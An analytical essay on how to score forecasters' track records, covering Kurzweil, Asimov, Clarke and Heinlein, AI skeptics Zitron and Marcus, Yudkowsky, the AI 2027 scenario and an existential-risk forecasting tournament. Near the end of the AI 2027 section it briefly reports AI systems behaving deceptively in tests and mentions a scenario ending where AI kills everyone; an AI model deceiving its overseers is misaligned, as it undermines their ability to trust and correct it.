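The scientists and their defenders have published replies. Singer said that his objection on second-hand smoke was to the statistics in a US Environmental Protection Agency report, which had used a looser standard of significance than usual. This objection was specific and readers could check it, but it counted against only one report, and later research supported the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

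Oreskes and Conway accuse Nierenberg of playing down the danger of climate change in a 1983 report by a committee that he chaired. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (2010), by his son Nicolas and two co-authors, argues that the report expressed the shared view of the committee, which included leading climate researchers. If so, the report is poor evidence that Nierenberg was unusually biased.

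Seitz's tobacco programme paid for serious medical research, including Stanley Prusiner's work on prions, which won a Nobel Prize. This is good evidence against the claim that the money bought fake science, but weaker evidence against Oreskes and Conway's argument that research into other causes of disease helped the industry draw attention away from smoking.

These replies are a reason to judge each scientist separately. They do much less to restore confidence in Singer's verdicts, because even if he was sincere on all four subjects, he still doubted each one.

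### Why collections of failed predictions give no rate

Like lists of false alarms, anthologies of mistaken dismissals, such as *The Experts Speak* by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky, can't show how often experts are wrong, because they include only the mistakes. A hundred mistakes could come from 200 dismissals or 200,000. Correct dismissals, such as explanations of why perpetual motion machines don't work, are left out because few people would buy a book of them.

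Newcomb complained that people made the opposite selection, citing the telegraph and the telephone as proof that humanity would also learn to fly while ignoring old problems that had turned out to be insoluble, such as squaring the circle. His forecast about flight was wrong, but this criticism was fair.

Anthologies also tend to lose the context of quotations. John Campbell, a biographer of Rutherford, warns in *Quotes By and About Rutherford* that quotations change over time and that people often use them in ways nobody originally intended. For example, the version of the "moonshine" remark in Today in Science History doesn't mention protons or what happens "on the average", so a claim about one kind of experiment looks like a claim about all atomic energy.

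In the magazine version of his essay, as quoted by Today in Science History, Newcomb also wrote that the twentieth century was "quite likely" to see natural forces that would let people fly between continents faster than a bird. In the book version, he called this only "not impossible", even though the Wrights had flown by then.

Checking a single story properly can take a lot of work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a 72-page report by Katja Grace on whether Szilard had really foreseen nuclear weapons and acted successfully to reduce the risk. She used primary sources and two interviews, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015).

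### Kurzweil's 86% and 7%

To estimate how often forecasters are right, a reviewer needs a list compiled without regard to how the predictions turned out. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu took the names on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. Patrick Dixon did best among those Luu could score, with 10% right. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right in the part of his 1997 book that Luu read.

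Ray Kurzweil, who is famous for predicting ever faster technological progress, was right 7% of the time by Luu's count, though he claims 86%. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who repeated Kurzweil's claim, reported that 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 127. Diamandis linked to a Wikipedia list of the predictions. Luu found an archived copy from the time and judged that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate had come true. A looser reading gave 7 out of 62, or 11%.

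The two assessments cover different numbers of predictions, so grading alone can't explain the gap between 86% and 7%. Kurzweil made the 147 predictions in the 1990s about 2009, while the Wikipedia list covers several decades and includes a prediction of a voice-activated typewriter by 1985.

A fairer comparison comes from Stuart Armstrong, who had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. According to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, they judged about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. They called around 30% simply true. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". The volunteers' verdict falls between 7% and 86%, far from either, but most of them graded only a small part of the list.

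### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned a more favourable review from Arb Research. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because their reputations rested on their stories rather than on correct forecasts. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and scored hundreds of predictions. Karnofsky reports the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The last column is a stricter calculation from the same figures.

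| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving those out | Share right, counting those as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

How near misses are counted changes each score by less than 10 percentage points, far too little to explain the gap between Asimov's 44% and Kurzweil's 7%. Luu accepts that the three writers did better than the futurists on Wikipedia's list, but thinks Arb was too generous. Arb marked as right some statements that something "may well" happen, which Luu would not have counted as predictions because they can't be wrong. Most of the writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb filled in each writer's average time horizon. Kurzweil usually named a year, which gave him an extra way to be wrong.

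### Why reviewers disagree

Reviewers can calculate different scores from the same ratings. When volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), 12% of the ratings were "true". Luu objects that volunteers chose which predictions to rate, so the 12% figure gives more weight to predictions that more people rated. He instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, and only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true".

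But averaging is also biased, because any disagreement between volunteers pulls a prediction's score towards the middle of the scale. This reduced the share of predictions counted as false too. About 52% of all ratings were "false", but only 32 predictions (30%) averaged 4.5 or more. So neither 12% nor 3% is a reliable measure of how often Kurzweil was right.

Scores also depend on who grades the predictions. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score Asimov's predictions from one article. The model gave the same score as Arb to 7 of the 10 predictions that both had found. This overstates how closely they would agree independently, because the model's scores were generally harsher at first and Spicer adjusted its instructions to bring them closer to Arb's.

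Accuracy rates also mean little without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Heinlein was right about 32% of the time overall, but on only 1 of the 17 resolved predictions that Arb rated as difficult. Asimov got 10 of his 21 difficult predictions right. Luu notes that Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as that cochlear implants would be widely used by 2019.

The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets, mostly against people who had made rash claims. Luu points out that this method can never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Caplan's record might therefore look like that of someone who always says "nothing will happen", but he chooses his bets, so his willingness to bet against a claim is some evidence that the claim is wrong.

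Luu thinks accurate forecasters know their subject in detail, while poor ones apply one big idea to everything. He rates the programmer Steve Yegge's predictions as about 50% accurate, and praises the forecasts in Microsoft's internal memos from the 1990s. But he recalled these examples because they had done well, whereas the futurists he compares them with came from an independent list, so the difference partly reflects how he chose them. Inside knowledge also didn't prevent Steve Ballmer of Microsoft from wrongly predicting that the iPhone had "no chance" of winning a significant market share. A big idea can mislead a skeptic as easily as an enthusiast. Luu later compared repeated forecasts that AI progress is about to stop with Kurzweil's repeated forecasts that progress will explode.

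Luu and Karnofsky also use track records to answer different questions. Luu asks whether anyone should rely on a futurist's specific predictions, and a 7% hit rate is too low for that. Karnofsky asks whether thinking about the distant future is hopeless, and he considers a hit rate of about half on hard questions good enough to take such forecasts seriously. He has an interest in a favourable result because he argues that AI could make the coming century the most important in history, though he says he chose the three writers without looking for good or bad ones.

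The most useful disagreement is about *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technology forecasts. Richard Albright judged about 45% of them accurate. Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser relied on that assessment, took Kahn and Wiener to have been 90% to 95% confident, and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that forecasters can be overconfident and still make interesting predictions that are reasonably likely to come true. The same list would have been well calibrated if Kahn and Wiener had given each forecast a 45% chance.

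## Scorecards of individual AI skeptics and warners

Several people have graded AI commentators much as earlier reviewers graded Ray Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov. In 2026 Luu reviewed predictions by the skeptic Ed Zitron, and David Goldblatt had language models grade the skeptic Gary Marcus. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, wrote a critical post in 2022 about the warner Eliezer Yudkowsky. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, has graded its own predictions, as has the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey of the field that belongs to neither camp.

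| Whose claims | Who chose them | Who graded them | Baseline | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Zitron | ChatGPT, after which Luu removed some | Luu | None on the same questions, only a loose comparison with futurists | Progress and finances |
| Gary Marcus | Language models, from his blog | Claude, with ChatGPT as a cross-check | None | Progress and finances |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Garfinkel, who looked for mistakes | Garfinkel | None | Mostly progress |
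| *AI 2027* | Its authors | Its authors | The scenario's own timetable | Mostly progress |
| *State of AI Report* | Its authors | Its authors | None | Progress, finances and politics |

None of the five scorecards tests a forecast of AI catastrophe, and none had one person pick the claims and another grade them without knowing who made them.

### Ed Zitron

Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped predictions that nobody could prove wrong and those that were almost bound to come true. He also overruled ChatGPT in some cases where he thought it had misread a post, which helped Zitron because most of those predictions would have failed on ChatGPT's reading. Luu graded the remaining predictions himself and judged nearly all of them wrong.

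Some of Zitron's misses concern technical progress. In 2024 he argued that language models would never make things up less often, which would have capped AI at its 2024 level. In a passage from that year collected by the commenter simianwords, he saw "no signs" that the transformer, the design behind language models, could do significantly more than it already did. OpenAI later released its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In January 2026 Zitron was still describing models as basically the same as a year before, though Luu notes that he admitted to limited improvement in the middle of the year.

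Zitron also misjudged companies' business prospects. Google forecast that its Gemini assistant would have 500 million users by the end of the year, and Zitron said the number was so unrealistic that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, should have been fired for it. Gemini reached 750 million. Zitron also thought the coding company Cursor had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion. He had said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. From 2023 to 2025, the operating profit of Google's parent, Alphabet, rose from $84 billion to $129 billion, and Microsoft's rose from $101 billion to $143 billion.

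Two of these claims also conflict with each other. If Google was desperate enough to push AI into every product, as Zitron said, it could have made Gemini's user count almost as large as it liked, so a target of 500 million was not absurd. Luu credits this point to a reader, Dennis Snell. Contradictions like this are useful because a listener can notice them before any forecast comes due.

Luu left out one well-known prediction. A Reddit commenter had said that Zitron wrongly predicted OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu read the original post and found that Zitron had predicted OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, so the prediction came true. But OpenAI itself expected its costs to exceed its revenue, so one of the two outcomes was nearly certain.

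Leaving near-certain predictions out of a scorecard is fair, because they can hide any number of errors. Suppose a commentator makes ten bold predictions with 99% confidence and all ten fail. Their Brier score is 0.98, close to the worst possible. If they add 990 safe predictions at 99.9% confidence, and all of them come true, the score improves to about 0.01, which is close to perfect. But the safe predictions don't help a reader judge whether to believe the commentator's next bold one.

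The review's main weakness is that it has no baseline. Luu thinks Zitron's reasoning is about average for the futurists he reviewed earlier, and closest in style to Kurzweil's. But the futurists were often predicting decades ahead, while Zitron was often predicting the next year or two. A comparison with what stock analysts or other AI skeptics said about the same companies at the same time would be more useful. Luu is also openly contemptuous of Zitron's work, and says that reading through it makes him careless. He expected his post to contain several errors, and has corrected one that a reader found. These problems matter less for facts anyone can look up, such as Gemini's user numbers or Alphabet's profits, than for the verdict on the whole list.

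In a Reddit comment that Luu quotes, Zitron says that his work is thorough and that this frustrates people whose own work is not. But when the journalist Timothy B. Lee checked a spreadsheet in which Zitron had estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue, he found that it counted the first ten days of March twice and treated the two months from August 21 to October 21 as one month.

Zitron's readers often reply that he isn't wrong, just early. That is a reasonable defence of an undated forecast of a crash, which could still happen, but not of a claim that models haven't improved over the past year, because that year is over. According to Luu, Zitron later wrote that attaching dates to predictions isn't very useful, and has made fewer dated predictions since. This will protect him from failures like the Gemini one, but it also means that a future crash will be weaker evidence in his favour.

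### Gary Marcus's 2,218 claims

Goldblatt's project is far larger. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, which he wrote as davegoldblatt, describes extracting 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts that Marcus published after May 2022 and scoring them against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Goldblatt found that Marcus was more right than wrong, and that he did best when he was specific and technical and identified a particular thing that was broken.

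Goldblatt gave more detail in a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces. The language model Claude rated 57% of Marcus's 120 claims about hallucination (false statements by language models) as supported and 41% of his 63 claims about a financial bubble as contradicted. A claim could also be mixed or still open, so the other 59% of the bubble claims were not necessarily right.

According to Goldblatt, the evidence most strongly contradicted a third group of Marcus's claims, that deep learning is "hitting a wall". Marcus made these claims more often as the contradicting evidence accumulated. Goldblatt calls Marcus's overall accuracy a distraction.

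He is right about that, because the total depends on what Marcus chose to write about. Someone who is right about 90% of their uncontroversial claims and only 30% of their bold ones scores 75% overall if three-quarters of the claims are uncontroversial. One commenter, cortesi, read the supported claims and found many that were vague, obvious or matters of opinion, including the statement that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Many entries also describe the present rather than predict anything, so being right about them is little evidence of foresight.

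Another commenter suggested following chains of claims and giving less credit for a true claim that Marcus uses to support a false one. This would suit his writing well, because he has often argued from the true claim that language models make things up to the conclusion that the industry will not make money. Scoring the two claims separately gives him credit for the premise without checking whether it supports the conclusion.

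### Grading by language models

No person checked the verdicts in Goldblatt's dataset. Claude gave each claim a status from its own judgment, without recording its reasons or sources. For example, it marked as supported the claim that Tesla's product names mislead drivers and may cause deaths. When a commenter asked what this was based on, Goldblatt said evidence existed, including investigations by the US road safety regulator, but agreed the dataset included none of it. He wrote that without such evidence, the dataset was closer to a first draft than a final verdict.

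ChatGPT's separate grading did use documents, covering 164 themes, but they came from the AI companies. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI's blog is an unlikely place to find support for a claim that OpenAI behaves badly. Goldblatt replied that this grading was only a cross-check on Claude's. When another critic objected that no person had checked the verdicts, he said that the two models agreed on the clearest groups of claims, such as those about security flaws and those about a bubble. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models were trained on much of the same text and can make the same mistake without copying each other, like the chicken-sexers in Barnett's story.

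Asking a language model whether language models are reliable is also somewhat circular, but it isn't obvious which way this would bias the result. A model trained by a company that Marcus attacks might score him lower, or it might repeat the many articles that agree with him about hallucination.

Two readers could check Claude's grading in a few days by each grading the same 100 claims, drawn at random and with Marcus's name removed. Their results would show how often Claude's verdicts match a careful person's, to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to tell a usable grader from a poor one. The check would be much less informative about small groups of claims, such as the 63 about a bubble. Only about three of those would be in the sample, so readers would need to grade all 63.

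The choice of categories can also bias the result. In *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*, the security writer Daniel Miessler had his own AI system grade his record. The original version sorted predictions into ten categories. Readers could see the categories and the writeups, and they objected that seven of the ten were ways of being right. Their objections led to an improved version, which has five categories and gives no credit for predictions that are still open.

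### The November sell-off

Goldblatt's grades for the bubble claims are out of date, because AI shares fell steeply eight months later. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite reached a record on October 6, 2026. On November 5 it fell 5.5%, its largest one-day drop since April 2025 (Ya Libnan, *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears*, 2026). This put the index in a correction, a drop of at least 10% from a recent peak. The broader S&P 500 lost 4.4% (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026).

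The immediate cause was the Democrats' win in the midterm elections, which made investors fear limits on building data centres. But Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors were already worried about borrowing costs and whether spending on AI would pay off. The worst losses were among chipmakers and "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out computing power. Shares in CoreWeave, a neocloud, fell 12% that day, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record.

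The market fell further later in the month. According to IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026), the chipmaker Nvidia lost 14% on November 20 after reports that regulators were investigating its accounting. Prices had partly recovered by December 1, when an analyst quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) thought sellers were "running out of ammunition". Three days later the Nasdaq dropped another 2.4%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) gives OpenAI's annualized revenue as about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target.

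Marcus (2026), in *Marcus on AI*, was quick to suggest on November 5 that the bubble "may finally have popped". Eight days later, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) recalled that he had warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, with price wars, no lasting advantage for any company and little profit. He also conceded that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected".

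The sell-off supports Marcus, though less than the headlines suggest. The Nasdaq drops by 10% every year or two, so a correction by itself would be weak evidence. The fall in the neoclouds is stronger evidence, because Marcus had given reasons to expect trouble there, namely their dependence on borrowed money and a few unprofitable customers. But he did not foresee what set off the decline, writing that "none of this was on my bingo card" about the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

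Suppose a fall this large within about three years had a 90% chance if AI shares were badly overpriced and a 50% chance if they were not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, which would raise a 50% belief in a bubble to 64%. Both chances are guesses, but the sell-off is unlikely to be decisive under other reasonable guesses, because shares in a new technology swing widely even when the technology succeeds.

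The timing of a bubble call also matters. The Nasdaq stood at about 13,600 when Marcus first raised the possibility of a dud, and closed at 24,187 on December 4, 2026. Someone who sold every technology share on reading that post would have missed a gain of 77%, even after the sell-off. A narrower call did much better. In September 2025 Marcus described the excitement over the software company Oracle's deal with OpenAI as "peak bubble", and *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026) puts the fall in Oracle's share price since then at about 61%. The Nasdaq was higher in December 2026 than at any time in September 2025, so Oracle's fall was not just part of a general decline. But this is a single call, and Marcus picked it out after it had succeeded.

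The economist Paul Krugman was more cautious than Marcus about the same events. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026), he calls AI shares a bubble but says he is less confident than he was about housing in 2005, because AI is a radically new technology and past patterns may not apply.

The sell-off supports Zitron's forecasts less. The companies he called dying or out of ideas were among those that fell least on November 5, when Alphabet and Microsoft each lost about 2%. If OpenAI or a large neocloud goes bankrupt, his financial claims will be much stronger, but as Luu points out, a bankruptcy would not support his claims about progress.

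### Turning the predictions around

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has suggested testing Marcus's predictions for 2024 by writing down the opposite of each one and asking which version fits the year better. The table shows this test for each of Marcus's seven short predictions.

| Prediction for 2024 | Opposite | Better fit |
|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten models as good as GPT-4 | Only one or two companies reach that level | Prediction, though there were more than ten |
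| No massive advance, with no GPT-5 or a disappointing one | A massive advance | Disputed: there was no GPT-5, but reasoning models appeared |
| Price wars | Prices hold up | Prediction |
| Very little protection from competitors for anyone | One company keeps a secure lead | Prediction on quality, opposite on number of users |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | A robust solution | Prediction |
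| Modest lasting adoption by companies | Wide and lasting adoption | Unclear, because "modest" has no number |
| Modest profits, split among many companies | Large profits, or none | Opposite for OpenAI, which lost billions |

Three of the seven predictions were right, one was wrong, and three depend on how they are interpreted. This is a respectable result and far better than Zitron's, but the second prediction, "no massive advance", matters more than the rest. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and announced a much stronger one, o3, that December. A reader who took the prediction to mean that the technology was levelling off would have been badly unprepared for the following two years, though it was right until August 2025 if it meant only that there would be no GPT-5.

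The test works well for identifying predictions that can't fail. Marcus warned in 2023 that generative AI *might* turn out to be a dud. The opposite prediction is that it might not, and both were true. When a prediction and its opposite can both be defended afterwards, listeners learn very little from the prediction.

One weakness of this method is that it gives as much credit for a safe prediction as for a daring one. Hardly anyone expected a robust solution to hallucinations within a year, so Marcus deserves little credit for doubting there would be one. Another weakness is that the result depends on how the scorer words the opposite of a prediction. Read literally, the opposite of "seven to ten models" is "some other number", which was true, since more than ten companies and laboratories had matched the original GPT-4 by the end of the year. It would be unreasonable to count that against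 Marcus, whose point was that OpenAI would lose its lead.

The same method could test a language-model grader by giving it Marcus's claims and their opposites in separate sessions. If the grader often marked both a claim and its opposite as supported, it would be responding to how plausible a sentence sounds, and its percentages would be unreliable.

Warners' predictions can go through the test just as easily, and the earliest of Yudkowsky's do very badly.

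### Eliezer Yudkowsky

Garfinkel's June 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post, "On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates", argued that people who worry about AI should give less weight to Yudkowsky's extreme pessimism because his record of dramatic forecasts is mixed. Garfinkel acknowledged cherry-picking the examples.

Yudkowsky's clearest forecasts are also his oldest, and neither came true. In 1999 he expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team could build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

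Garfinkel's third main example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that a single project might go from modest ability to overwhelming power very quickly, without much computing power. Hanson expected gradual progress spread across the whole economy.

A hand-picked list of errors can't show how often someone is wrong, just as a list of failed technology scares can't show how often such warnings are wrong. But Garfinkel had the narrower aim of showing that Yudkowsky's confidence, which some readers treated as evidence in itself, is not a reliable guide. A few very confident failures are enough to show that, however many correct forecasts Garfinkel left out.

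The usual reply to the two early examples is that Yudkowsky was about 20 and has long since disowned them. On his website, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. This is a fair reason to discount them, especially since changing his mind was inconvenient. He had set up an institute to build advanced AI as fast as possible, and then concluded that doing so could kill everyone. But in both the early forecasts and the later ones, he is very confident, mainly on the basis of argument, that a technology nobody has built will be fatal, so a critic can reasonably ask what he does differently now.

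Events since 2022 partly support each side of Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. Progress has come from a few very large companies that spend enormous sums on computing power and have stayed fairly close to one another, which is not what Yudkowsky described in 2008. But Hanson had stressed the slow accumulation of many specialised tools, and Yudkowsky was closer on that point, because a handful of general-purpose models have taken over many separate tasks. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky claimed as evidence for his side the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which passed the best human players within days by playing against itself.

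The best test of Yudkowsky's judgment is his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, because both gave probabilities for the same event. In February 2022, Christiano recorded their forecasts of whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

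Yudkowsky gave this result a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so it favours Yudkowsky's view of AI progress over Christiano's by 2 to 1. If no AI had managed it, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Yudkowsky therefore earned some credit, though he too had been willing to say that it probably wouldn't happen. The exact terms also leave some room to dispute whether the systems qualified.

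Unlike the others, this scorecard comes with a baseline, because someone else answered the same question in advance. But it covers only one question, about AI progress. It doesn't show whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right about catastrophe, about which Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* gave critics far more to check because it describes events month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and three others. In the scenario, AI systems become better than the best human programmers in early 2027, speed up AI research and become superhuman at everything by about the end of that year. In one of its two endings, the AI systems then kill everyone.

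AI 2027 predicted that AI agents would score 85% by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best published score that summer was about 75%. The scenario's authors graded all their predictions for 2025 in February 2026 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The scenario's superhuman programmer was due in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take about 35 months and arrive around March 2028. This estimate is rough because, in the scenario, AI accelerates its own development. A small delay in reaching that stage would postpone everything after it, while a stronger acceleration than assumed could make up the lost time.

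Whether 65% is a good result depends on what other people expected. If a moderate skeptic had predicted a quarter of the scenario's pace, reality would have been 2.6 times as fast as the skeptic's forecast, while the scenario was about 1.5 times as fast as reality. The scenario would have been the more accurate forecast, even though it was too aggressive. It would have been less accurate than a forecast of 60% of its pace.

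A public tracker instead rated the scenario's predictions one by one. In April 2026 it listed 53, of which 27 (51%) were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. That share isn't a hit rate, because a prediction that is on track can still fail, and one that isn't due until late 2027 can't yet be a miss. The scenario was doing very well if most of the other 26 had not come due, but badly if most were already late.

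It would also be wrong to expect all 53 predictions to come true. The authors described one fast path in detail, and some of them thought the main events would probably come after 2027. If each prediction had an 80% chance, about 42 would come true on average, and the chance of all 53 coming true would be less than 1 in 100,000.

The tracker found that safety problems, such as AI systems behaving deceptively, were tending to arrive early. This is the part of the record most relevant to catastrophe, and skeptics should credit the forecasts for it, though mostly for predicting the problems rather than for showing that catastrophe will follow. Someone who expects engineers to keep AI under control could also have expected deceptive behaviour in tests, and might even welcome it, because problems in weaker systems are easier to study and correct. For example, if early safety problems had a 90%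 chance when AI is heading for catastrophe and a 60% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, which would raise a 5% belief in catastrophe to 7.3%.

The authors graded themselves, so they could have been lenient. That risk is limited because they had published many of the numbers in advance, which lets outsiders repeat the comparison, and because they reported that their forecasts had been too fast, which is the criticism their opponents would have made.

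### Hits, misses and difficulty

Each edition of the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. The total so far is 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

| How partial hits count | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| As misses | 48% |
| Left out | 59% |
| As hits | 67% |

How partial hits are counted changes the score by almost 20 percentage points, but the predictions' uneven difficulty is a much bigger problem. The 2023 edition predicted that international AI governance would make limited progress beyond voluntary commitments and that a song made with AI would reach the top ten of a major music chart. The song prediction was harder because it required something that had never happened, whereas anyone who expects diplomacy to be slow could have made the governance prediction.

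Whether 33 full hits out of 69 predictions is a good record depends on how likely the predictions seemed beforehand. If an informed outsider had given each a 20% chance, they would have expected about 14 to come true, and 33 would be remarkable. At 70% each, they would have expected about 48, and 33 would be poor.

Knowing the average difficulty isn't enough either. Suppose that, leaving out the partial hits, the report gave each of the remaining 56 predictions a 60% chance, which is close to the share that came true. Its Brier score would be 0.24. An outsider who gave each one a 30% chance would score 0.33, which is worse. A second outsider who gave 90% to each of the 33 predictions that came true and 10% to each of the 23 that failed would have an average probability of 57%, almost the same as the report's. But their Brier score would be 0.01, because they separated the predictions that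 came true from those that failed, while the report gave them all the same chance.

A grader needs to know how likely each prediction looked to well-informed people when it was made. Forecasting tournaments record such probabilities in advance. Someone who grades a commentator's old blog posts usually has to guess them, and people easily misremember a surprise as something everybody expected.

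## Forecasting tournaments on AI progress and AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, asked AI skeptics and warners the same questions and recorded their probabilities. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats, and 89 were superforecasters, a title they had earned through their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

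### The gap between experts and superforecasters

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages of the tournament. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Next the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of argument, and then everyone submitted new individual forecasts. Participants could earn money for accuracy and for written arguments that persuaded others, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

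The totals in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the AI figures come from a post Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
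| More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 12% | 2.13% |

Extinction here includes any fall in the population below 5,000. The groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat. Even so, when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they won't face embarrassment for being wrong for decades. The format may also have contributed. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement recalled slow replies and mostly anonymous teammates, and one had wanted to arrange calls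 to discuss the disagreements in depth.

The 3% doesn't measure what AI researchers in general believe, partly because only about 30 AI experts answered the AI questions. According to commenters citing the original report, about 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out.

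Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, but nobody had tested that.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate overall as superforecasters. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members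 of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The no-change rule is close to Alexander's rock, and it succeeded partly for the same reason, since many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

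Participants expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

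The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. If specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, the AI experts did better partly because AI happened to advance quickly in this period. Two fields are too few to establish that tendency, but they are a reason not to judge the experts' skill by the AI results alone.

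The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Knowing that someone scored well on these 38 questions is therefore almost no help in guessing whether they are a warner or a skeptic about catastrophe.

One likely reason is that worried and unworried people often gave similar short-run forecasts. If a worried group gives an event a 30% chance and an unworried group gives it 28%, the event favours the worried group by only 1.07 to 1 if it happens. Karger and colleagues found that people very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, so near-term questions can't do much to distinguish them from everyone else. Another possible reason is that 38 questions on several subjects give only a rough measure of anyone's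 skill.

### Why 65 to 1 is too much

Experts and superforecasters gave different forecasts on some of the AI questions. Three of these were about tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long passages). Another was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The likelihood ratio in each row is the experts' probability for what happened divided by the superforecasters'.

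| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

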